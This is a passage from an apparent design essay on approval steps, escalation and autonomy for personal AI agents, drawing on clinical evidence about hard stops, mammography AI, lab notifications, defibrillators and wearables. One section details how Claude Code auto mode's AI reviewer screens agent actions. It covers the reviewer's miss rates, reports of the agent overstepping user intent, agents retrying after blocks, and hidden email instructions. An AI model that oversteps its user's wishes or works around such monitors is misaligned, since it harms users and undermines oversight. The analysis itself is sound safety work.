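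The best-known trial of a strong block took place at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. When a clinician tried to combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding on warfarin much more likely, the software showed an alert and refused the order. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the alert as "nearly hard-stop" in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. A clinician who thought the antibiotic was urgent could phone the pharmacy, or state in the alert window that it was meant to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia.

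The team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. After 57 percent of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, that happened on 13.5 percent of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

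The hospital's review board stopped the trial early because four patients did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive. Two others went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. Only 52 patients in this group had orders that triggered the alert, so about one in 13 was affected. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

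The trial shows that a strong block changes what people do, but it doesn't show whether the block helps patients. To find that out, the team would have had to compare the delays with the bleeding the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar write that this comparison would require a further review of patients' records.

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in 2018. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them, but, as in the earlier research, no study compared how often the two led to adverse events. Three of the ten studies that covered users' experience found poor acceptance and workarounds. In one, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy note template because it contained hard stops. In another, they seem to have entered false data to stay below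 an alert threshold. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) advises hospitals to involve physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to reduce this risk.

A personal agent's user can get around an approval step more easily than a doctor can. If every payment over $150 requires a typed explanation, the user may type "ok" each time or raise the limit to $5,000. The developer should require the extra effort only for rare actions that could do serious harm, and every block needs a way past it that works when the user needs it. For example, if the agent refuses to order a medicine on a Saturday because the pharmacy has flagged an interaction, the user needs the number of a pharmacist on duty. Otherwise, they could go without the drug until Monday.

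### Who judges first

PRAIM, a German breast screening study, tested a way to limit deference to AI by letting radiologists judge first in the cases that matter most (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The 119 radiologists in the study could use an AI system called Vara MG. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a senior colleague.

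The system's "safety net" shows no alert while the radiologist reads the scan. If the radiologist calls the scan normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, the safety net displays an alert and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist then looks again and accepts or rejects the suggestion. The study reports how many examinations reached each stage.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 260,739 |
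| The AI found the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had read it as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman came back for more tests | 541 |
| The tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert for about one examination in 117 and accepted 48 percent of the alerts, a far higher share than for most drug warnings. One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, for a total of 204 cancers. These were 12 percent of all cancers found in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They did not call back more women for tests when using AI.

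PRAIM let radiologists choose case by case whether to use the AI viewer instead of randomizing. Some used it mainly for scans that the AI had already tagged as normal, which biased the comparison so badly that the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

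By contrast, radiologists can see the "normal" tag before they read the scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those the AI had not classified. They found cancer in 20 of 154,891 tagged examinations (0.13 per 1,000) when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and in 25 of 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) when neither did. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference.

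#### The Swedish trial

In the AI group of Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 before any radiologist read it. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

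*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial with 105,915 women. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12 percent fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial shows that AI support was no worse than standard reading by this measure, but it does not show that AI support prevented interval cancers. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

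MASAI is better evidence than PRAIM that AI support works, because it randomized the women. It also shows that people can do well when the machine goes first, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Neither study directly compared the two orders, so the main evidence for letting the person judge first comes from the experiments on deference in the previous section. PRAIM shows that this order is practical on a large scale.

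A personal agent can use the safety net where the user has an opinion. To move a clinic appointment, it can list the free slots without recommending one, let the user choose, and speak up only if the choice clashes with the calendar. For the electricity bill, it can show this bill and the last one, and offer "pay" and "query" as equal choices. It should hold back only its recommendation, not facts such as the bill having doubled.

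The method helps less when the user has no basis for a first opinion, for example about whether two medicines interact. Having the user guess and then correcting them takes longer than showing a warning, and the guess gives the developer little evidence about whether the warning was right.

### Letting software review first

Some screening programs are testing AI that clears scans without any radiologist. In a Spanish study, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and both cancer detection and recalls rose by about 15 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it screens them:

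1. **Fixed rules** let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, along with edits inside the project folder and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. **A fast filter** checks everything else. A language model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. **A slower check** follows if the filter objects. The model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
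4. **A block** goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, and it blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the files and systems it protects. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

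If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then at these rates the reviewer would block about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistaken. A person would soon ignore alerts that were wrong this often, but here the agent responds to each block by trying another way.

There are some actions the reviewer is not allowed to approve. Anthropic includes data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, among the actions that auto mode should never allow. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own prohibitions. A prohibition works only if the model recognizes the action.

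#### Handing over to the user

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If it is running without a way to ask, it stops.

The handover limits how long an agent can keep trying to get past the reviewer. But it sends the most suspicious work to a person, and in Anthropic's experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did. The first request after a handover should therefore look different from an ordinary one and list what the reviewer blocked and why.

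Allowing three attempts also gives an agent that keeps trying a dangerous action three chances to get it approved. If the reviewer catches 83 percent of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 43 percent. Similar attempts probably get similar verdicts, so the real figure should be lower, and most retries are presumably safer than the original. Still, an agent that handles bank payments should stop the first time the reviewer blocks it for a serious reason.

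#### What the reviewer gets wrong

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

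Our agent's reviewer could make the same mistake with the instruction "Sort out my insurance". It might recognize that cancelling a policy is serious and still accept the instruction as permission to cancel. A developer can avoid relying on the reviewer's judgment here by requiring the user to name any irreversible action before the agent takes it.

### When two reviewers share an error

A second model adds little as a reviewer if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. At auto mode's launch, both were Claude models, so they may well have had similar blind spots.

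Anthropic's main protection is to limit what the reviewer reads. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and hidden instructions in an email can't mislead both the agent and the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer also did better without this material. But it can't always tell where a detail came from. If the user writes "Cancel my appointment" and the agent picks one of three, the reviewer can't see whether the agent had good grounds for its choice.

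Hiding text doesn't help when both models have learned the same wrong assumption, for instance that tidying an inbox includes deleting old mail. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 percent of real actions in which Claude overstepped, but only 5.7 percent of artificial attempts to leak data. A model may be more likely to overlook mistakes that a similar model would make. But the two sets also contained different kinds of action, which could explain the gap instead.

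Even a person and a model miss some of the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the model reviewer blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. The testers helped least with the commands the model missed, probably because some dangerous commands look ordinary to both.

Mammography offers a more encouraging example. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares which of 95 cancers an AI and human first readers missed. The AI missed eight, and seven of them appeared as masses. Fifteen were missed by at least one human, and only seven of those were masses. The numbers are small, but two reviewers that miss different kinds of errors can catch more together than either does alone.

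A developer can get some of this variety by adding a check that doesn't use a language model. Hossain and colleagues' monitor uses fixed rules to track what went into each file. When it could block actions, one agent completed unauthorized actions in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52, and finished 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The monitor would block readings.csv if it had a complete record of the export, even if the file looked reasonable to two language models. It would not detect a misread meter, but a few lines of code that compare each bill with the last four would.

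## Acting when there is no time to ask or nobody answers

An approval step protects the user only if they see the question in time. They may be asleep, on a flight or in surgery when the electricity bill is due. If they don't answer, the agent doesn't act, which is fine for buying a new television but not for refilling a medicine that is about to run out.

Every question needs a deadline, a default action if the deadline passes without an answer, and a next person to contact. The agent should state the deadline and the default in the question so that the user knows what will happen if they don't reply: "If I don't hear from you by 7:30 p.m., I'll pay the usual $120 and ask the supplier to check the meter reading."

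An agent gains no new authority when the user doesn't answer. Its default has to be either something the user has already allowed, for example through a standing order, or doing nothing.

### Choosing the default

Bounded deferral gives the latest time to ask. The agent also needs a plan for what happens after that:

1. Estimate what delay will cost, and find the last moment when acting still helps.
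2. Choose the least harmful step that the user can reverse.
3. Send a reminder, through a different channel if the first message got no response.
4. Contact the backup person while they still have time to act.
5. Report what happened and what the user can still change.

Suppose the doubled electricity bill is due at midnight and the user has not answered since yesterday. The bank stops making same-day payments at 8 p.m., so the agent has to decide by then. It doesn't know whether the supplier has misread the meter. It has three possible defaults, whose costs here are invented but plausible.

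| Default | Cost if the bill is right | Cost if the bill is wrong | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | $15 late fee | $15 late fee | $15.00 |
| Pay the full $240 | None | $40 of trouble getting a refund | $20.00 |
| Pay the usual $120 and query the rest | $5 fee on the balance | None | $2.50 |

Part payment is the best default unless the bill has less than an 11 percent chance of being wrong, in which case paying in full costs less. The user should agree to part payments when setting up the rule for bills, since some suppliers may treat a part payment as a missed one. The agent sends one reminder by text at 5 p.m. At 6:30 it asks the user's partner, whom the user has authorized to approve household bills. It makes the part payment at 7:30 and reports it that evening.

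The prescription is a harder case. The blood pressure tablets run out on Sunday, and the pharmacy closes at 1 p.m. on Saturday. The standing order would normally cover a new box, but the doctor wrote about the medicine on Thursday, which is one of the order's exclusions, so the agent asked the user and got no answer. The doctor may have stopped the drug, but doing nothing is also risky because stopping some blood pressure drugs suddenly is dangerous.

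The least harmful step is to ask the pharmacy on Friday afternoon to check whether the prescription is still current and, if so, to set aside a box, which the user can decline to collect. The pharmacist is also a better backup than the user's partner because the question is medical. The agent should keep trying to reach the user, tell them what it has arranged, and leave any advice about taking the tablets to the pharmacist or doctor.

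Fraudsters can also exploit deadlines. "Pay by tonight or lose your account" is a standard line in scam emails, and an agent that acts when time runs out could be easy to rush. The agent should confirm a deadline through the supplier's own website or the user's account before starting a countdown, and it should never take an action on the "never" list, even to meet a deadline.

### Messages that people read but did not act on

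A reminder may get the user to open a message but not to act on it. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans at a Texas veterans' hospital and its clinics. After two weeks, 18 percent of the alerts were still unopened. After four weeks, 92 of the results (7.7 percent) still had no follow-up, such as another test or a call to the patient.

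Follow-up was missing for 7.3 percent of the alerts that someone had opened and 9.7 percent of those nobody had opened, a difference that chance could explain. A clinician had opened the alert in about 71 of the 92 cases without follow-up. The delays mattered because 26 of these 92 patients eventually received a new diagnosis, including 11 with cancer.

The odds of missing follow-up were about twice as high when the system alerted both the clinician who ordered the scan and the patient's regular doctor than when it alerted only one person. Singh and colleagues suggest that each may have assumed the other was following up, and seven of the clinicians they phoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible. But the system sent a second alert only when someone other than the regular doctor, such as a trainee or a specialist, had ordered the scan. Those patients' care was already split between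 people, which could have caused delays even with a single alert.

A personal agent should ask one person at a time, and tell the other when responsibility passes, rather than sending the same question to the user and their partner and relying on one of them to deal with it. In an emergency it may have to contact several people at once, but it should then ask one of them to confirm that they are taking charge.

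Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, describe a later trial that tested escalation in steps. Software and reviewers found patients whose possible signs of cancer had received no follow-up. For 369 of these patients, the team emailed the clinician, phoned a week later if nothing had happened, and contacted the clinic's director if nobody answered the phone.

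| Step | Patients | Followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Secure email | 369 | 41 (11%) |
| Up to three phone calls | 328 | 225 (69%) |
| Clinic director | 11 | 5 (45%) |

These figures exaggerate the advantage of phoning, because the email had one week to work, while the final check came seven months after the original finding. In that time, 52 percent of patients in the control group got their evaluation without any message from the team. With all three steps, the figure was 73 percent, so the escalation raised the rate by about 21 percentage points.

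For 92 of the 98 patients who never got follow-up, the team had reached a clinician or nurse by phone. The procedure moved on to the director only when nobody could be reached, so a successful call ended it even if no test followed. An agent would make the same mistake if it closed a question once the user had opened it or replied "will do". The agent should keep the matter open until the bill is paid or the tablets arrive, or until the user says they have decided against it.

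### Confirming that someone has taken over

Medical laboratories have a stricter procedure for results that suggest a patient may be in immediate danger, such as a very high potassium level. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations from 2019, advises laboratories to report these critical results within 30 minutes. If they report by phone, the person who takes the call should read the result back. If they send the result electronically, they need a way to confirm that someone received it.

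*Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* (Delgado Rodríguez, Pastor García and colleagues, 2019) describes how a hospital in Majorca reports critical laboratory results. When a critical result appears, the laboratory's software opens a notification request. A member of staff phones the doctor or nurse in charge and records who made the call and who took it. If the patient is not in hospital and nobody can reach the doctor, the laboratory calls the emergency services.

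In 2017 the laboratory reported 4,118 of its 5,601 critical results this way, with a median delay of about three minutes for urgent tests and 17 for routine ones. Only 14 attempts failed. Staff chose not to phone about most of the other results, partly so that unnecessary calls would not make urgent ones seem less important. For troponin, a sign of heart damage, they reported only the first abnormal value.

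Even a confirmed handover did not always lead to recorded action. In a sample of 100 emergency patients, doctors acted on every result, for instance by starting a treatment or ordering more tests. Among 86 outpatients, the records showed action for only 54. Doctors may have had good reasons not to act on some results, or may have acted without writing it down.

Laboratories often lack a procedure for failed notifications. *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of 69 Nigerian laboratories, found that 51 had no procedure for when a clinician could not be reached, and 40 had set no time limit. Automatic messaging does not solve this problem on its own. At a South African hospital described in *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*, clinicians acknowledged only two thirds of critical results within 24 hours, and they responded no faster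 to automatic texts than to phone calls from the laboratory.

A phone call and a read-back make sense for the few events in which the agent hands a serious problem to someone else, but they would be excessive for most household matters. If the watch registers a hard fall and the user doesn't respond, the agent should text the user's sister and ask her to reply that she is going to check. A delivered text is not a handover, so if she doesn't reply within a few minutes, the agent should try the next contact or the emergency services.

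### When people can call for help but don't

People may also fail to use a backup that exists. Many hospitals have a medical emergency team with intensive care skills. Ward staff are supposed to call the team when a patient meets set criteria, such as very low blood pressure, or when they are seriously worried about the patient.

The MERIT trial, published in 2005, tested these teams in 23 Australian hospitals. After two months of baseline measurements, the hospitals assigned to have a team spent four months training staff and then ran the system for six, according to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths. Its rate was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without them, which is not a significant difference.

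Part of the reason may be that staff called the team to only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. *Rapid response systems* offers an explanation. Nurses traditionally recorded the signs that a patient was getting worse, but had neither the authority nor the training to act on them. They told a junior doctor, who told a more senior one, and the problem could take hours or days to reach someone able to deal with it. Four months of training may not have been enough to change that habit.

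*Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that fewer than half of the patients who needed urgent intensive care in MERIT had met the criteria. It also reports that staff in both groups of hospitals referred about 90 percent of the patients who did meet them to intensive care teams. Many of these patients were presumably getting help through the usual channels, so the new system had less to add.

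MERIT doesn't show that emergency teams are useless. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, which found fewer deaths at a single hospital, argues that MERIT included too few hospitals given how much they varied. It also notes that its hospital prepared for 12 months and made 5.6 times as many calls per patient as MERIT's hospitals. But all its patients had had major surgery, so they probably needed more calls anyway.

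#### Martha's Rule

England has since extended the right to call to patients and their families. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in a hospital where staff had not responded to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse, and patients, families and staff can all call for a rapid review.

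NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers the first 19 months of calls.

| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

If these calls are counted as alerts, their positive predictive value is 32 percent, which is better than that of many automated alerts in earlier sections. Some of the other calls were also useful, for example by drawing attention to a delayed medicine or test. The volume was manageable, at 1,180 calls in March 2026 in a system with about 1.5 million admissions a month.

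The callers noticed problems that the hospitals' scoring systems missed. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. For 1,816 (81 percent) of the 2,255 deterioration calls with an earlier score on record, the score would not have triggered a review. Of those 1,816 calls, 69 percent led to a transfer or another change in treatment. NHS England advises caution with these figures because it did not collect them to compare the two methods. We also can't tell from them how many of these patients would have got the same treatment a little later, or whether fewer patients died.

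Martha's Rule depends on people knowing about it. In a 2025 survey described in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), 32 percent of the public had heard of it, and people with more education were four times as likely to know about it. An early evaluation found barriers for people who were isolated, had poor literacy or didn't speak the language well. Adamou (2026) reports in *Martha's Rule to Expand Across England's A&Es* that the government is expanding the scheme to every emergency department in England by March 2028.

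A personal agent could use a small version of this. If the user's sister gets a strange email from the agent, she should be able to pause its outgoing mail and ask the user to look. She should not be able to do more than that, because a stranger could impersonate her. The user also needs a button that sends any matter for review, even when the agent detects no problem. Someone who lives alone may have nobody to name as a backup, so their agent needs to ask earlier and choose more cautious defaults.

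### How a defibrillator decides to shock

Sometimes there is no time to contact anyone. An implanted defibrillator has to act by itself because a person in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that pumps almost no blood, loses consciousness within seconds.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator begins by checking whether the heart rate has stayed above a programmed limit for a programmed time, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. Many devices then examine the signal's pattern to tell a dangerous rhythm from a harmless fast one. The device may first try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid pulses that can stop some fast rhythms painlessly, and then give a shock if the rhythm continues.

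Doctors used to think that implantable defibrillators needed low heart-rate limits and short waits before treatment to prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. They accepted some unnecessary shocks in exchange for faster treatment. In 2012, Moss and colleagues tested that assumption in MADIT-RIT, a trial that randomized 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device.

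| Programming | Wait before treatment, by heart rate (beats per minute) | Risk of inappropriate treatment | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds at 170–199; 1 second at 200 or more | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Higher limit | 2.5 seconds at 200 or more; no treatment below that | 79% lower | 55% lower |
| Longer wait | 60 seconds at 170–199; 12 seconds at 200–249; 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 76% lower | 44% lower, but possibly by chance |

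Treatment for truly dangerous rhythms also became less common, without worse outcomes for patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower episodes stop by themselves. It also suggests that the pacing bursts may have done harm, and calls the results "hypothesis generating". The trial was designed mainly to reduce inappropriate treatment, so its evidence on that is stronger than its evidence on deaths.

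A different trial, ADVANCE III, supports the case for waiting. On the standard setting, devices detected a fast rhythm once 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were too fast. The longer setting required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 12 more beats take less than four seconds. Patients with the longer setting had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not faint more often. In an editorial that Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", while accepting that devices would then miss some important rhythms.

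For a personal agent, the lesson applies to problems that often go away on their own. A strange pending charge may disappear overnight, and a supplier may correct a bill before anyone complains. In these cases, checking again before acting does little harm. Waiting doesn't help with an expiring prescription, which only gets more urgent.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes letting patients confirm through a phone app whether they need treatment. A patient who doesn't answer may be unconscious, so silence should lead to treatment, whereas a payment should not go ahead without an answer.

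### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, but too much can make them lose consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a program that controls the pump. Every few minutes, the program reads the sensor, predicts the person's glucose level, and raises, lowers or pauses the insulin.

Several features limit the damage from a mistake. The program makes only small adjustments and can't exceed maximum doses. It can use later readings to correct its decisions, although it can't take back insulin it has already delivered. If the sensor stops working, the pump returns to a preset rate and alerts the user. Alarms also warn of problems the program can't fix, such as an empty insulin reservoir or glucose that keeps falling after the pump has paused. Most systems still rely on the user to enter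 meals, because insulin acts too slowly for the program to compensate after a large one.

Brown and colleagues tested such a system in a six-month randomized trial with 168 people, published in 2019. The control group also had a sensor and a pump but adjusted their insulin themselves. With automation, the share of time glucose was in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while in the control group it remained at 59 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person in the automated group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, a problem the program could not correct by raising the dose.

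### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Defibrillators and insulin systems have earned their independence under conditions that an agent with a mailbox mostly doesn't have.

| | Defibrillator | Insulin system | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for acting | Heart rhythm | Glucose readings | Mostly text, some of it from strangers |
| Possible actions | Pacing or a shock | More, less or no insulin | Payments, messages, bookings, orders and many others |
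| When it learns the result | Within seconds | Over the next hours | After days or weeks, or never |
| When it can't cope | Stops after a set number of shocks | Returns to a preset rate and sounds an alarm | Depends on the task |

Late feedback is probably the most serious gap. An insulin system that gives slightly too much can adjust after the next few readings, but an agent that pays a fraudulent bill may not detect the mistake until the real supplier complains. The agent also has no single safe mode. Stopping all activity protects the bank account but lets a prescription lapse, so the designer has to choose a fallback for each type of task.

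A designer can recreate these conditions for a few narrow jobs, such as freezing a payment card after signs of fraud. The agent can require two independent signals, such as a purchase abroad while the user's phone is at home. Its only available action is the freeze, which the user can reverse in seconds. It can check with the bank that the freeze worked and then alert the user. A false alarm could still leave the user unable to pay for petrol late at night, so the agent should leave a second card working.

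## Telling a person about signs of illness without feeding health anxiety

An agent can't take back a message about the user's heart the way it can unfreeze a payment card it froze by mistake. Someone who reads that their pulse looks irregular may spend the evening checking it, and may still worry after a normal result the next day. Silence is risky too, because an odd reading is occasionally the first sign of a serious illness.

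### The cycle behind health anxiety

Health anxiety is worrying more than the evidence warrants about being or becoming seriously ill. Many people have a mild form at times. The severe form is illness anxiety disorder, once known as hypochondria. According to UT Southwestern's *Illness anxiety disorder*, people who have it focus so closely on real but minor sensations that these come to seem like signs of the worst possible illness.

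The worry sustains itself in a cycle:

1. **Trigger:** the person notices a sensation or a reading, such as a skipped heartbeat.
2. **Alarm:** they take it as a sign of danger.
3. **Checking:** they measure again, search online or ask somebody.
4. **Relief:** a normal result or a kind answer calms them for a while.
5. **Doubt:** the relief fades, and they check again.

The relief after checking makes the person more likely to check again, and they never find out that the fear would have passed without checking.

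*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a researcher's study of their own use of ChatGPT during panic attacks over three years, describes one such episode. The researcher felt dizzy and measured a blood pressure of 150/90. On the second measurement, the top number was nearly 160. Half an hour and more than 30 measurements later, the reading was "finally" 125/79.

A background agent could strengthen every step, although researchers have measured only some of these effects.

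| Step | What the agent could add | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It watches the pulse all day and finds oddities the user would never have felt. | Measured: many people who get a watch alert have no arrhythmia on later tests. |
| Alarm | It sends an unrequested message when no doctor is there to explain it. | Partly measured: some people report anxiety after alerts. |
| Checking | It supplies a new reading whenever the user asks. | Association only: people with wearables monitor their symptoms more. |
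| Relief | It answers the same question for the tenth time without losing patience. | Chatbot users describe this, but nobody has measured how common it is. |
| Doubt | It remembers old worries and may bring them up again. | Inferred |

### What happens after a watch alert

Alerts about an irregular pulse are rare. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports on the Apple Heart Study, which followed about 419,000 Apple Watch owners who said they did not have atrial fibrillation. The watch alerted 0.52 percent of them. Some of these people then wore an ECG patch, which records the heart's electrical activity, and it showed atrial fibrillation in 34 percent of those who wore it. *Apple Heart Study results* (Muoio) reports that about 57 percent of the people who got an alert said they sought medical care.

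*Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar Fitbit-funded study of 455,699 Fitbit users. Fitbit's program checks the pulse while the wearer is still, in five-minute windows that each overlap the last by half. It sends an alert after 11 irregular windows in a row, so the irregular rhythm has to last at least 30 minutes. About 1 percent of users got an alert. Among those who then wore a patch for a week and returned usable data, the patch showed atrial fibrillation in 32 percent.

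In the same study, however, when the program detected an irregular rhythm again while the person was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation in 221 of 225 cases, or 98 percent. Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, and people put the patch on a median of 19 days after the first alert, so a week of normal patch readings does not prove that the alert was false. People with a second detection were also the most likely to have the condition.

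After a first alert, an agent can tell the user that about one in three people who got one had the condition confirmed in the following weeks, and that a second alert makes the condition much more likely. Telling users that the first alert is 98 percent certain would frighten many of them needlessly, but it would also be wrong to say that two alerts in three are false. The one-in-three figure is uncertain too, because only 1,057 of the 4,728 people with an alert returned a usable patch.

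Doctors seem to confirm fewer cases in ordinary care. *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse* (Wyatt, Poole and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the records of 264 Mayo Clinic patients who came in after an Apple Watch showed an abnormal pulse. For 41 of them, the notes mentioned an automatic alert. Doctors ordered tests for 29 of the 41 and diagnosed six with a heart rhythm problem they could act on. Of the 15 who had an alert but no symptoms, one had such a problem.

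These rates are probably too low, since the review covered only four months and doctors did not run a standard set of tests. The review also shows that people outside the intended group use the feature. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, did not intend the alert for people under 22 or those who already have atrial fibrillation, and users have to confirm that neither applies before they switch it on. Yet 9 percent of the patients were under 22 and 22 percent already had the diagnosis, although some of them may have checked their pulse on the watch themselves. An agent with access to the user's medical records could check both points instead of relying on the user's confirmation.

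### Whether wearables make people worry

Rosman and colleagues (2024), in *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being*, studied 172 people with atrial fibrillation, with an average age of 73, of whom 83 used a wearable. Wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment than those without wearables. About a fifth of them felt anxious when notified of an irregular rhythm, and about a fifth always contacted their doctor. Over nine months, they also had more ECGs, heart scans and ablations (procedures that destroy the tissue causing the abnormal rhythm) than similar patients without wearables.

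The study can't show that the devices caused any of this. People who already worry about their heart, or whose symptoms are getting worse, have more reason to buy a watch. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but a medical record may not show how worried someone was beforehand. The arrhythmia itself may also cause anxiety. *Mental Health Across the Atrial Fibrillation Continuum* warns that anxious symptoms may develop while the condition is still undiagnosed.

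More care isn't necessarily worse, either. Some of the ablations may have helped, and UNC Health's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety* (2024) acknowledges that nobody knows whether the patients who contacted their doctors needed to. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, several patients found continuous tracking highly valuable. One used an Apple Watch to confirm symptoms and decide when to cut down on alcohol and caffeine. These patients had a diagnosis and knew what to do with a reading, unlike the user in our example.

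Rosman and colleagues call for randomized trials. A company could run one fairly easily by switching notifications on for a random half of consenting users and comparing the two groups' worry, doctor visits and diagnoses a year later.

### Normal tests and early diagnoses

A normal test result may not put a user's mind at rest after a false alarm, which weakens one argument for accepting some false alarms. Rolfe and Burton's 2013 meta-analysis covered 14 randomized trials that compared diagnostic testing with no testing in patients who were unlikely to have a serious disease. Testing did not produce a lasting reduction in worry about illness, general anxiety or symptoms, though it may have slightly reduced later visits to the doctor.

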